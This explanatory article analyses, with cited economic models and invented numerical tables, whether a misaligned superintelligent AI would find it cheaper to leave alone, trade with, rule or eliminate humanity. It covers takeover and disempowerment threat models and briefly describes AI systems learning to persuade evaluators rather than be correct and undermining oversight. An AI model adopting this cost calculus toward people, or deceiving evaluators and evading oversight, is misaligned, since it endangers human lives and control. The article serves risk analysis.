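# Capability asymmetry between AI and humans: when coexistence or elimination costs the stronger party less

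## Four options for a stronger party, and what each costs

Capability asymmetry means that one party has far greater economic, scientific and military capabilities than another. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to think about a future in which AI systems are far more capable than people and do not share their goals. Such systems might leave humans alone, trade with them, rule them or eliminate them. Which of these would cost the AI least, and does the answer change as the gap widens?

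The two parties are the population of AI systems in use at a given time and the human population. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, defines them the same way and treats an AI's "preferences" as a summary of what it reliably does. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI has an inner life.

Some writers infer from human weakness that people would be easy to kill, and others that they would hardly be worth killing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, stresses how easy it would be, and its *The Problem* (2024) likens people to the crabgrass on a construction site. Mohseni cites Barnett (2024) for the view that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Nate Soares of MIRI answers hopes of this kind in *But why would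 the AI kill us?* by pointing out that people who have built one such AI could build another.

Both readings start from human weakness, which makes humans easier to kill but also easier to guard, feed and ignore. The saying "we don't trade with ants", which people use to dismiss the hope that AI will trade with humans, covers only half of this. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, gives the reasoning behind it: ants have nothing humans want, and if they did, humans could just take it. Grace thinks this explanation is broadly wrong. Stealing also takes resources, and the stronger party has to compare them with what its other options would take.

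### Misaligned AI and superintelligence

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers, or humanity, intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give the system an imperfect stand-in for the goal they intend. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but didn't make the answers more correct. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

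Neither case involves ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intent, and they call "will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question.

Misalignment also comes in degrees, and a badly misaligned AI can still give human welfare a little weight. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson assumes the extreme case, an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Mohseni lets the weight vary from zero to one. Below, "care" means this weight, the extent to which an AI values human welfare for its own sake.

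MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and other definitions are similar. As a lower bound, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, so that each does about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments would still take time. Nobody has built such a system, so the argument is about what one would do.

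Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with no interest in humans could still have a use for what they own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is an AI that exists to make as many paperclips as possible. In Thompson's version, the AI needs zinc to make the paperclips, and the zinc belongs to humans.

### The four options

The AI could leave people alone and get its zinc elsewhere, from ground nobody uses or from asteroids. It would then give up the human zinc and leave humans free to do as they please, which might include building a rival.

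The stronger party could trade. In Thompson's example, it offers humans the market price for their zinc in cash, effort or computing power. It gets the zinc without a fight, and humans get something they value more.

The stronger party could rule people, let them keep mining, and take a share of their output every year. If it wants output in future years, it has a reason to keep them alive and productive. But ruling requires overseers, and the people it rules may resist.

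The stronger party could instead eliminate the weaker one and take its territory. In a dispute over one territory, elimination can mean expulsion, because the losers can go somewhere else. For humanity as a whole, elimination means death, because there is nowhere else to go.

The first three options are forms of coexistence, which covers any arrangement that the weaker population survives, pleasant or not. Thompson argues that "misalignment and vast disparities in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe", because trading or ruling will often benefit the stronger party more than destruction. MIRI replies that the case for trade no longer holds once one partner has more to gain from overpowering the other. Both general claims can be true, but Thompson and MIRI disagree about the size of the gains.

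An AI could also eliminate humanity without aiming to. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a page titled *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* It predicts that an AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. MIRI describes a scenario in which self-replicating machines spread exponentially, and their waste and heat make the planet uninhabitable within a few months. Humans die in this scenario because the AI doesn't use resources to keep the Earth habitable.

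### Elimination and disempowerment

Public discussion mixes the fear that AI will kill everyone with the fear that society will be handed over to AI, which humans could survive. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, pleaded with people not to accept a "handover" of society to AI.

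Disempowerment is humans' loss of control over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki define its permanent form as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, and they note that humans could still survive and even prosper materially. They define extinction as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The two outcomes need separate arguments, because people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, and an argument that humans will go extinct has to explain why nobody intervenes, adapts or holds out. Disempowerment may happen without a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for decisions.

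Elimination takes everything from humans, including control, and rule takes control from them by definition. The effect of the other two options on human control is less clear. People living on a reserve that AI systems could close at any time would be alive and perhaps rich, but they would have no say over anything outside it.

Some writers count that as a catastrophe in itself. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Carlsmith concedes that someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future of their own would consider the loss smaller. Soares thinks losing the rest of the universe matters far more than whether humans end up dead or on a spare asteroid. A commenter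 on his post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families are killed.

Another commenter under the same post estimated the chance of extinction if a misaligned AI takes over, calling the figures extremely rough. They gave a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-in-three chance that it kills everyone, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about one in three. The commenter later judged both outcomes notably less likely than that. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can consider takeover much more likely than extinction.

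### Adding up the costs

A simple account helps to keep the costs apart. It is a device for this discussion, taken from none of the writers named, and its core is one line:

*yearly net cost of coexistence = management + resources occupied + expected harm − supply*

Management is what the stronger party spends on taxing, confining or guarding the weaker one. The resource term is the value of the land, energy and materials that the weaker party takes up and the stronger party could have used. Expected harm is the damage the weaker party might do, multiplied by its probability. Supply is the value of what the stronger party gets from the weaker one, minus what it gives in return. These amounts differ by option. Leaving people alone reduces management but gives up supply, and ruling them does the reverse.

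Elimination has a one-off cost. Dividing a yearly cost that continues forever by the discount rate gives the equivalent one-off cost today. The discount rate is how much less the stronger party counts a cost for each year it is delayed. At 5%, a cost of 1 a year forever is equivalent to a cost of 20 today. Elimination costs less when the alternative's yearly net cost, divided by the discount rate, exceeds the one-off cost of elimination.

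Here are some invented numbers. Let one unit be 1% of what the stronger party produces in a year.

| | At first | Capability up tenfold | Resource cost falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Resources occupied | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Yearly net cost** | **−1** | **2.6** | **−0.1** |
| Net cost for ever, at 5% | −20 | 52 | −2 |
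| One-off cost of elimination | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheaper option | Coexistence | Elimination | Coexistence |

At first the stronger party gains slightly more from humans than it loses, and killing them would take a full year's output, so coexistence is clearly the better option. It would still be better if supply halved to 5. Humans would then be a burden of 4 a year, worth 80, which is less than the 100 needed to kill them.

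Then the AI's output grows tenfold. The value of human work, the cost of guards, the damage humans can do and the cost of eliminating them stay the same in absolute terms, so each shrinks to a tenth of its former share of output. The resource term stays at 3, assuming the AI has become ten times as productive with any given piece of land, which makes the land humans occupy worth ten times as much to it. Coexistence now costs 2.6 a year, or 52 in all, against 10 for elimination.

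The third column supposes that the AI has grown by spreading into new territory, so that the human share of what it could use has shrunk as well. Coexistence again costs less, as in the first column, because dividing every term by ten cannot change which side of the comparison is larger. The effect of a wider gap therefore depends on which costs fall fastest. In this example the choice depends on the resource term, which has to drop from 3 to below 0.9 before coexistence costs less.

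The choice also depends on how patient the AI is. Thompson finds that a patient AI treats humans better, because humans in his model are a net benefit and a patient AI values the future benefits more. Where humans are a net burden, a patient AI has more reason to eliminate them. In the second column, an AI that discounted the future at 30% a year would let people live, because the burden of 2.6 a year would then add up to less than the 9 for elimination.

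How the real terms would move is disputed. Most arguments suggest that supply would fall. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same book's website, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem a superintelligence would have. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that an AI population's dependence on humans can favour treating them well, but that the effect weakens as the AI becomes more autonomous. There is less agreement about the other terms.

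| Term | Expected effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|
| Supply | Falls, as AI systems learn to do without human work |
| Management | Disputed: guards get cheaper, but Soares thinks killing people is easier than monitoring them |
| Resources occupied | Disputed: the AI has better uses for the same ground, and can also reach more ground elsewhere |
| Expected harm | Falls relative to the AI's output, as Mohseni assumes, unless humans can build a rival AI |
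| One-off cost of elimination | Falls, perhaps to nothing if death is a by-product of industry |
| Care | No agreed direction |

If the AI's ordinary growth would kill humans anyway, elimination carries no additional one-off cost to deter it, so any positive net cost of coexistence makes elimination the less costly option. This follows from the elimination row, but the worked example doesn't show it.

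If the AI cares about humans, that care is a further benefit of coexistence and is subtracted from the yearly net cost along with supply. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for it would be enough. He adds that the preference could go either way, since an AI might want humans gone. His argument only works if the resource term is very small, no larger than in the third column. With the second column's numbers, the AI would have to value human survival at more than 2% of everything it produces.

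## When the stronger party needs the weaker one

According to most arguments, supply is the one among the costs and benefits above that will shrink. Mohseni works out how far it can shrink before trade leaves people worse off than they were before AI. The paper responds to the common hope that if AI depends on human labour, institutions and infrastructure, each side will need the other and both will want the relationship to go well. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who says that people stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI complements their work.

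Mohseni borrows the term "mutualism" from biology to describe a relationship in which humans and the AI both do better than they would without each other. In an exchange mutualism, both would benefit even if the AI gave human welfare no weight and handed over resources only as payment.

### The model

One unit of resources stands for everything the two sides could divide, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on nine quantities.

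| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | κ | The AI's output, measured by its own goal, per unit of resources |
| Independence | θ | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without any human contribution |
| Sustaining share | x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| Human productivity | s | How much humans get out of resources: 1 before AI, higher with it |
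| Restoring share | x_h | The share that makes humans exactly as well off as before AI |
| Care | α | The weight the AI gives to human welfare |
| Bargaining power | p | The AI's advantages in patience, commitment and speed |
| Human cost of conflict | δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI cost of conflict | γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

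The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. The payoff is zero when humans have nothing, grows more slowly as their share increases, and never reaches 1. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so humans can match that baseline with only 1/*s* of the resources. If AI makes resources four times as productive, for example, humans need a quarter of them.

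The AI produces κ(1 − *x*) if humans get at least the sustaining share. If they get less, human work stops and the AI produces a fraction θ of that amount. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, with care as the weight on the human payoff.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. For humans, it can be worse than the pre-AI baseline, because rejecting an offer doesn't remove the AI. An AI that outbids people for land and energy leaves them with less even if nobody fights. If humans would lose half the baseline in a conflict, their disagreement point is about 0.32.

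Leverage is what the weaker party can withhold from the stronger one, or the harm it can inflict. Mohseni sets the AI's cost of conflict to zero in most of the results, so humans' only leverage in those results is what they can withhold.

### What an AI without care will pay

Suppose the AI does not care about humans. If it works alone with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share *x* that is at least the sustaining share, it produces κ(1 − *x*). Sharing therefore increases its output only if κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ. If it gives humans less than the sustaining share, it loses those resources and gets no human work in return.

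So the AI will give humans at most 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Humans come out ahead of the pre-AI baseline only if they get more than the restoring share. Both sides can gain only if

*θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)*

With *s* = 4, the restoring share is 0.25. If the sustaining share is smaller, say 0.05, exchange can keep people above the baseline only while independence is below 0.75.

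| Independence | Most the AI would give | Human payoff at that share | Compared with 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Above |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | Above |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Below |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | Below |

When independence is between 0.75 and 0.95, people are worse off than before AI, but the AI still gains from keeping them at work if they will accept as little as the sustaining share. Once independence reaches 0.95, even that share exceeds what human work brings in. Within this range, an AI that doesn't care about people has a reason to keep them alive, but not to maintain their old standard of living. "Exchange fails" in this model means that humans drop below that standard, which is a much weaker claim than that the AI would do better to eliminate them.

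The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, which cancels because it multiplies both what the AI gets with human help and what it gets without. An AI a thousand times as capable loses a thousand times as much output if people stop working, but giving them any given share of its output also means giving up a thousand times as much.

This differs from the worked example in the previous section, where supply shrank as capability grew, because that example held the value of human work fixed. In Mohseni's terms, that means independence rose. If people instead did a job that all other work had to wait for, such as running the only factory that makes the AI's chips, a more capable AI would lose more from the factory closing, because it gets more out of each chip. Mohseni says explicitly that the model assumes, rather than shows, that independence rises with capability. New tasks for humans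 might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

The limit of 0.75 is only an illustration. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, the restoring share would be 0.01, and with a small enough sustaining share, exchange could work up to an independence of 0.99. Nobody has measured these quantities for a future AI. Whatever the numbers, at full independence, every unit that an AI leaves to humans is a loss to it if it does not care about them.

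### Who gets the gains

Humans may not gain even when a deal could benefit both sides. Mohseni uses the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Bargaining power gives one side's gain more weight in that product.

The case that looks best for humans is one where the AI produces nothing without them. With *s* still at 4, the sustaining share at 0.05 and the human cost of conflict at 0.5, equal bargaining power gives humans about 40% of the resources and a payoff of 0.80, well above the baseline. In this example, humans fall below the baseline once the AI's bargaining power passes about 0.78 out of 1. At 0.85, they get about 21% of the resources and a payoff of 0.56. As the AI's power approaches 1, they get under 10% and a payoff of 0.32, the same as if bargaining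 had failed.

Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which is what they would get if no deal were made. Workers may accept poor wages from an employer who can't run the factory without them, if they would go hungry before the employer ran out of money. An AI that produces nothing without people might not have that much power over them. The model takes bargaining power as given, so it can't show whether this is so.

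Mohseni also follows one hypothetical path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. On this path, exchange stops protecting people when independence reaches about 0.34, although the condition above would allow protection up to 0.67. Mohseni then tested the model more broadly by solving it for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The exchange condition held in 62.3% of them, but humans ended up above the baseline without any care from the AI in only 36.8%. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

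Human groups may also undercut one another. Suppose several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs. If one asks for a payoff of 0.6, another can accept 0.5 and win the contract, and the bidding continues until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff. This happens even if the AI badly needs the input. Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, control over something the AI can't get from anyone else. A coalition of all the suppliers would have a chokepoint.

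In one computed example, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline even if the AI doesn't care about it, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI's care to stay above their baseline at an independence of 0.5. Mohseni built in part of this gap by giving everyone else less bargaining power and a higher cost of conflict. If they had the elite's values for both parameters, they wouldn't need the AI's care at 0.5 either.

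### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can always find something to trade, even with a partner who is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this argument to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He grants that AI may become better than humans at every task but claims that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

His example is a medical appointment. An AI that uses one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor, and a human doctor can produce $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so it makes more sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the appointment to the human. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

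The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI but doesn't limit people. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, since human brains don't use any. He thinks it would remain one even if computing got cheaper, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society has more valuable uses for AI, which compete for computing power.

Smith's numbers translate loosely into the model's terms. The AI and the human doctor produce $2,200 together, and the AI produces $2,000 without her. The AI's independence is therefore about 0.91, and it would pay at most 9% of the total for her work. If there were ten units of computing for each doctor, she would add about 1%. She has a comparative advantage in both cases. Mohseni makes the same point more generally, arguing that comparative advantage shows that independence is below 1, but that people also need what they add to be worth more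 than the share they live on.

Smith responds to the shrinking percentage by arguing that people in a society made rich by AI would pay far more for human services, perhaps $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He assumes that the customers are human and that people own the AI and receive its profits. He lists the possibility that AI will come to own its means of production as a separate worry. This part of his argument mostly fails for a misaligned AI that controls its own output, because the AI has no use for a doctor and human customers would have little to spend beyond what it paid them.

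Smith also states a more relevant exception. Unlike computing, energy is something both people and AI need. If making more computing required only more energy, it could be advantageous to starve people and run AI on the energy that would have fed them.

Suppose that a day of human work saves the AI computing that uses 2 kilowatt-hours, and that keeping a person alive for a day takes 20 kilowatt-hours. If energy is the only scarce input to computing, the AI will give at most 2 kilowatt-hours for the day's work, which isn't enough to live on. If chips are scarce too, the computing saved may be worth as much as 50 kilowatt-hours. The person has a comparative advantage in both cases, but can earn a living only when chips are scarce.

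Smith expects chips to stay scarce. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and infers that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. Rising factory costs are weak evidence about the price of computing, because newer factories also make much more powerful chips. He also expects governments to stop AI from taking too much energy, and when he republished the essay in 2026, he called for legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use. Relying on governments is reasonable for an AI that people control, but it doesn't help much against one that governments can no longer restrain.

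Other writers dispute the step from comparative advantage to wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down far from the situations it was built for. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that the principle implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or how people divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the wage at which everyone finds work can be too low to live on, and mentions horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

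*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a formal economic model of how wages could stay high for a long time and then drop. It divides work into tasks of differing complexity, which machines take over one after another. Wages remain high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Past a threshold, machines and workers can replace each other in the next task to be done, and the wage falls to what the same work is worth when a machine does it. This can happen before every task has been automated. Smith, who discusses the model, stresses that the collapse in wages is large but not total. Whether people can live on what remains depends on what food, land and energy cost by then, so his exception matters here too.

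### How far AI depends on people in late 2026

The newest figures concern AI research, and most come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how much of its own research AI performs, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but is fully autonomous in none of the areas that Anthropic measured.

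Claude also writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review has become the bottleneck. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit how much is gained by speeding up another part. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

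An AI could do 99% of the tasks in a process and still produce nothing alone, if the last 1% is essential and only people can do it. Figures like these therefore don't show that an AI can work without people. The figure for full autonomy is closer to the model's input, and at Anthropic it is zero.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since made an outside check. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is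 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Human researchers still control the process. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR also sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and it found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

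Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The employees' own estimates need even more caution. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. That is hard to compare with a 1.9-fold rise in the growth of benchmark scores. People may overestimate the help they get, or their output may not be what limits progress.

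All of these numbers leave out physical work. People build and run the chip factories, build the data centres, run the power stations, and make and repair the robots. An AI that did all of its own research would still need people for this work. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. The paper recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

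AI's independence also depends on how long it would have to manage alone, so a single number for independence is incomplete. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, some data centres would keep running for a while. Their chips could last for years with power and repairs, but replacing them takes the whole supply chain. Measured over a decade, AI's independence today is close to zero, even at a company where it leads a quarter of the research.

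AI's dependence on people gives humanity a lot of leverage, but few individuals hold much of it. Chip engineers and grid operators supply things that AI needs and that are hard to replace quickly. Most other people don't, so they depend on those who do, or on the governments over them, to use that leverage on everyone's behalf.

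## Ruling and taxing instead of eliminating

An AI that humans can't restrain can take what they produce without bargaining for it. But people who expect to lose everything they make stop producing, so an AI that also wants next year's output has to leave them some of it. On this argument, humans could survive under such an AI even if it cares nothing for them.

### Olson's bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), makes the argument about human rulers. The argument grew out of a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, year after year, and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits would have robbed them and left.

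Olson explains the preference by what each kind of bandit stands to gain later. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. People then produce very little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect part of every future harvest. He gains by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile, by stopping anyone from killing or maiming his taxpayers, and by providing public goods. A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to that income. Olson calls this stake in the output of the whole territory an "encompassing interest".

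The ruler's self-interest also pushes taxes up. Suppose people would produce 100 units untaxed and 1 unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects 25 units at a rate of 50%, 9 at 90% and nothing at 100%. He picks 50%, the rate that collects the most, so his subjects produce 50 units and keep 25.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of the stationary bandit argument treats the ruler as close to a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. A ruler who wants something other than revenue may wreck his tax base to get it. An AI that wants only paperclips would fit Olson's assumption better than Stalin did, because lost output means fewer paperclips. Whether a real misaligned AI would have such a simple goal is unknown.

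### When humans can still punish theft

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to superintelligence in a preprint from November 2025, revised in June 2026. In the first and mildest model, the AI wants zinc and can buy or steal it, and humans are still strong enough to respond to theft. They can ignore it, or they can take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on electricity and computing, or the loss of internet access. For the AI, theft without punishment is best, buying is second best and theft with punishment is worst.

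The threat works only if humans would carry it out. If they lose 30 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing it, they will punish it, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. If punishing it would lose them 50, they will let the theft go, and the AI will steal. Thompson accepts that humans may tolerate some theft by AI, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. The comparison is less reassuring if the AI is gaining power, because a series of thefts, each too small to be worth punishing, could leave it too strong to punish at all. A model with a single theft leaves out this possibility.

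### The condition for taxing

A much stronger AI could evade or undo any penalty. Thompson then considers two cases. In the first, humans can flee to a rival AI. In the second, harsher case, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. That AI can buy human output, tax it, or take everything.

Let *S* be the gain from taking everything once, *T* the yearly tax, and *s* the yearly take after ruin, when people have little reason left to produce. The discount factor *d* is the weight the AI gives to a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth *S* now plus *ds*/(1 − *d*) from the later years. The AI never buys, because taxing brings in more. It taxes rather than steals if

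*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is the extra amount the AI would get today by stealing. The left side is the discounted output it would lose as a result.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition becomes 90*d* ≥ 60, so *d* must be at least two thirds. Taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190 at *d* = 0.9, but at *d* = 0.5 taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

Two thirds is a low threshold, because it corresponds to discounting the future at 50% a year, which would be extremely impatient for a person. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital system can have backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future.

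In Olson's account, a ruler's horizon also depends on how secure his rule is, so a long life doesn't guarantee a long horizon. A ruler focused only on surviving the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it. An AI that expects a rival or a successor model to replace it also has a short horizon, however durable its hardware. If its discount factor would otherwise be 0.95, a 30% yearly risk of losing control lowers it to 0.665, just below the threshold.

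### When human output is no longer worth taking

The AI can tax humans only if they produce something. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that they would, because the AI would leave the zinc to humans and save its processing power for work such as interstellar engineering. But in Mohseni's terms, the contribution of human work falls to zero as the AI's independence approaches 1.

*S* need not shrink when human labour loses value, because what an AI could seize from humans today includes land, ore and machines, which keep their value. In the table, *S* stays at 100 while the tax falls, and the take after ruin is always a quarter of the tax.

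| Yearly tax *T* | Take after ruin *s* | Lowest *d* at which the AI taxes | Same threshold as a yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0 | None below 1 | None above 0% |

As *T* approaches zero, the AI has to be almost perfectly patient to keep taxing. When *T* is zero, the condition becomes *dS* ≥ *S*, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies, so the AI takes everything. If *S* fell in proportion to *T*, the threshold would stay at two thirds. In this model, people who own a lot and produce little are therefore in the most danger.

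Ruling also has a cost, so *T* must be what remains after paying it. An AI that collects 4 a year and spends 5 on overseers would do better to stop. Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own subsistence to pay for guarding him. A survey of ethnographic accounts found almost no references to slaves among the simplest societies, but many among more advanced agricultural ones. In many places a defeated tribe could also move away, and Olson notes that the earliest states emerged mainly where deserts, mountains or coasts prevented this. Humanity would also be unable to leave, but an AI would have reason to rule it only if human output more than covered the cost of guarding people.

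Thompson's thief leaves its victims alive and robs them again the next year. The model doesn't let the thief clear people off the land and put something more productive there. Adding that option changes the result. Suppose machines on the same land would yield 60 a year, against 40 from taxing humans. Suppose also that removing the humans uses up 100, which is everything the AI seizes from them. Removal then brings nothing in the first year and 60 in every later year. The AI prefers taxing only if *d* is below two thirds. At *d* = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and removal is worth 540. Patience therefore makes the AI more likely to remove people, whereas it protected them in Thompson's model.

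Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison also suggests when that protection would end, since ranchers sell the herd when the land would earn more growing wheat.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* makes a similar point about trade. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he would get more than $77 of use from it and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. An AI may value zinc highly and still have no reason to keep human miners if its own machines can dig up the zinc more cheaply.

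### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last model, the AI has no stake in next year's taxes. It gets one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people. Humans move first, so theft may not be as certain as it looks. They can build up a large stock for sale or make only what they need themselves.

Suppose the AI would gain 100 by stealing a large stock of goods, 60 by trading, 45 by ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere, and 10 by stealing what people keep for subsistence. If humans build up the large stock, the AI steals it. If they don't, it gains more by ignoring them than by stealing. Its other option is to pay now for goods that humans will make later. The gain of 60 then arrives after a delay, so the AI pays in advance if its discount factor over that delay is at least 45/60, or 0.75. In general, the factor must be at least *I*/*E*,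 where *I* is the gain from ignoring humans and *E* the gain from trade. An AI below the threshold leaves people alone at subsistence. Humans don't need to organise a strike to withhold goods, because anyone who builds up a large stock will lose it.

The model comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in late nineteenth-century west central Africa. Caravans, commonly of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of firearms, and most of the villages they visited were unprotected. The villagers kept their stocks low and asked for payment first, then took months or years to deliver. One trader wrote that nobody could trade there successfully without giving credit. Once a caravan had paid, it also had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

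Credit to producers worked because a caravan could not carry off the goods until someone had hunted the elephant or collected the rubber. It worked poorly against raiders who wanted the people themselves, since a village can't hold back its own inhabitants. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the more important trade, but often mentioned it in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had replaced them. Their reports show that credit was widespread, but they are a poor guide to how many villages the caravans plundered anyway.

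Most of what a misaligned AI might want from humans is more like the slaves than the ivory. Land, power stations and ore already exist, so humans can't hide them by refusing to work. Humans can withhold Thompson's zinc only as long as the AI needs them to mine it.

The form of payment also matters. The villagers asked for alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which they used up before the caravan could come back and take them. An AI that gave humans a power station as an advance could take it back the next day.

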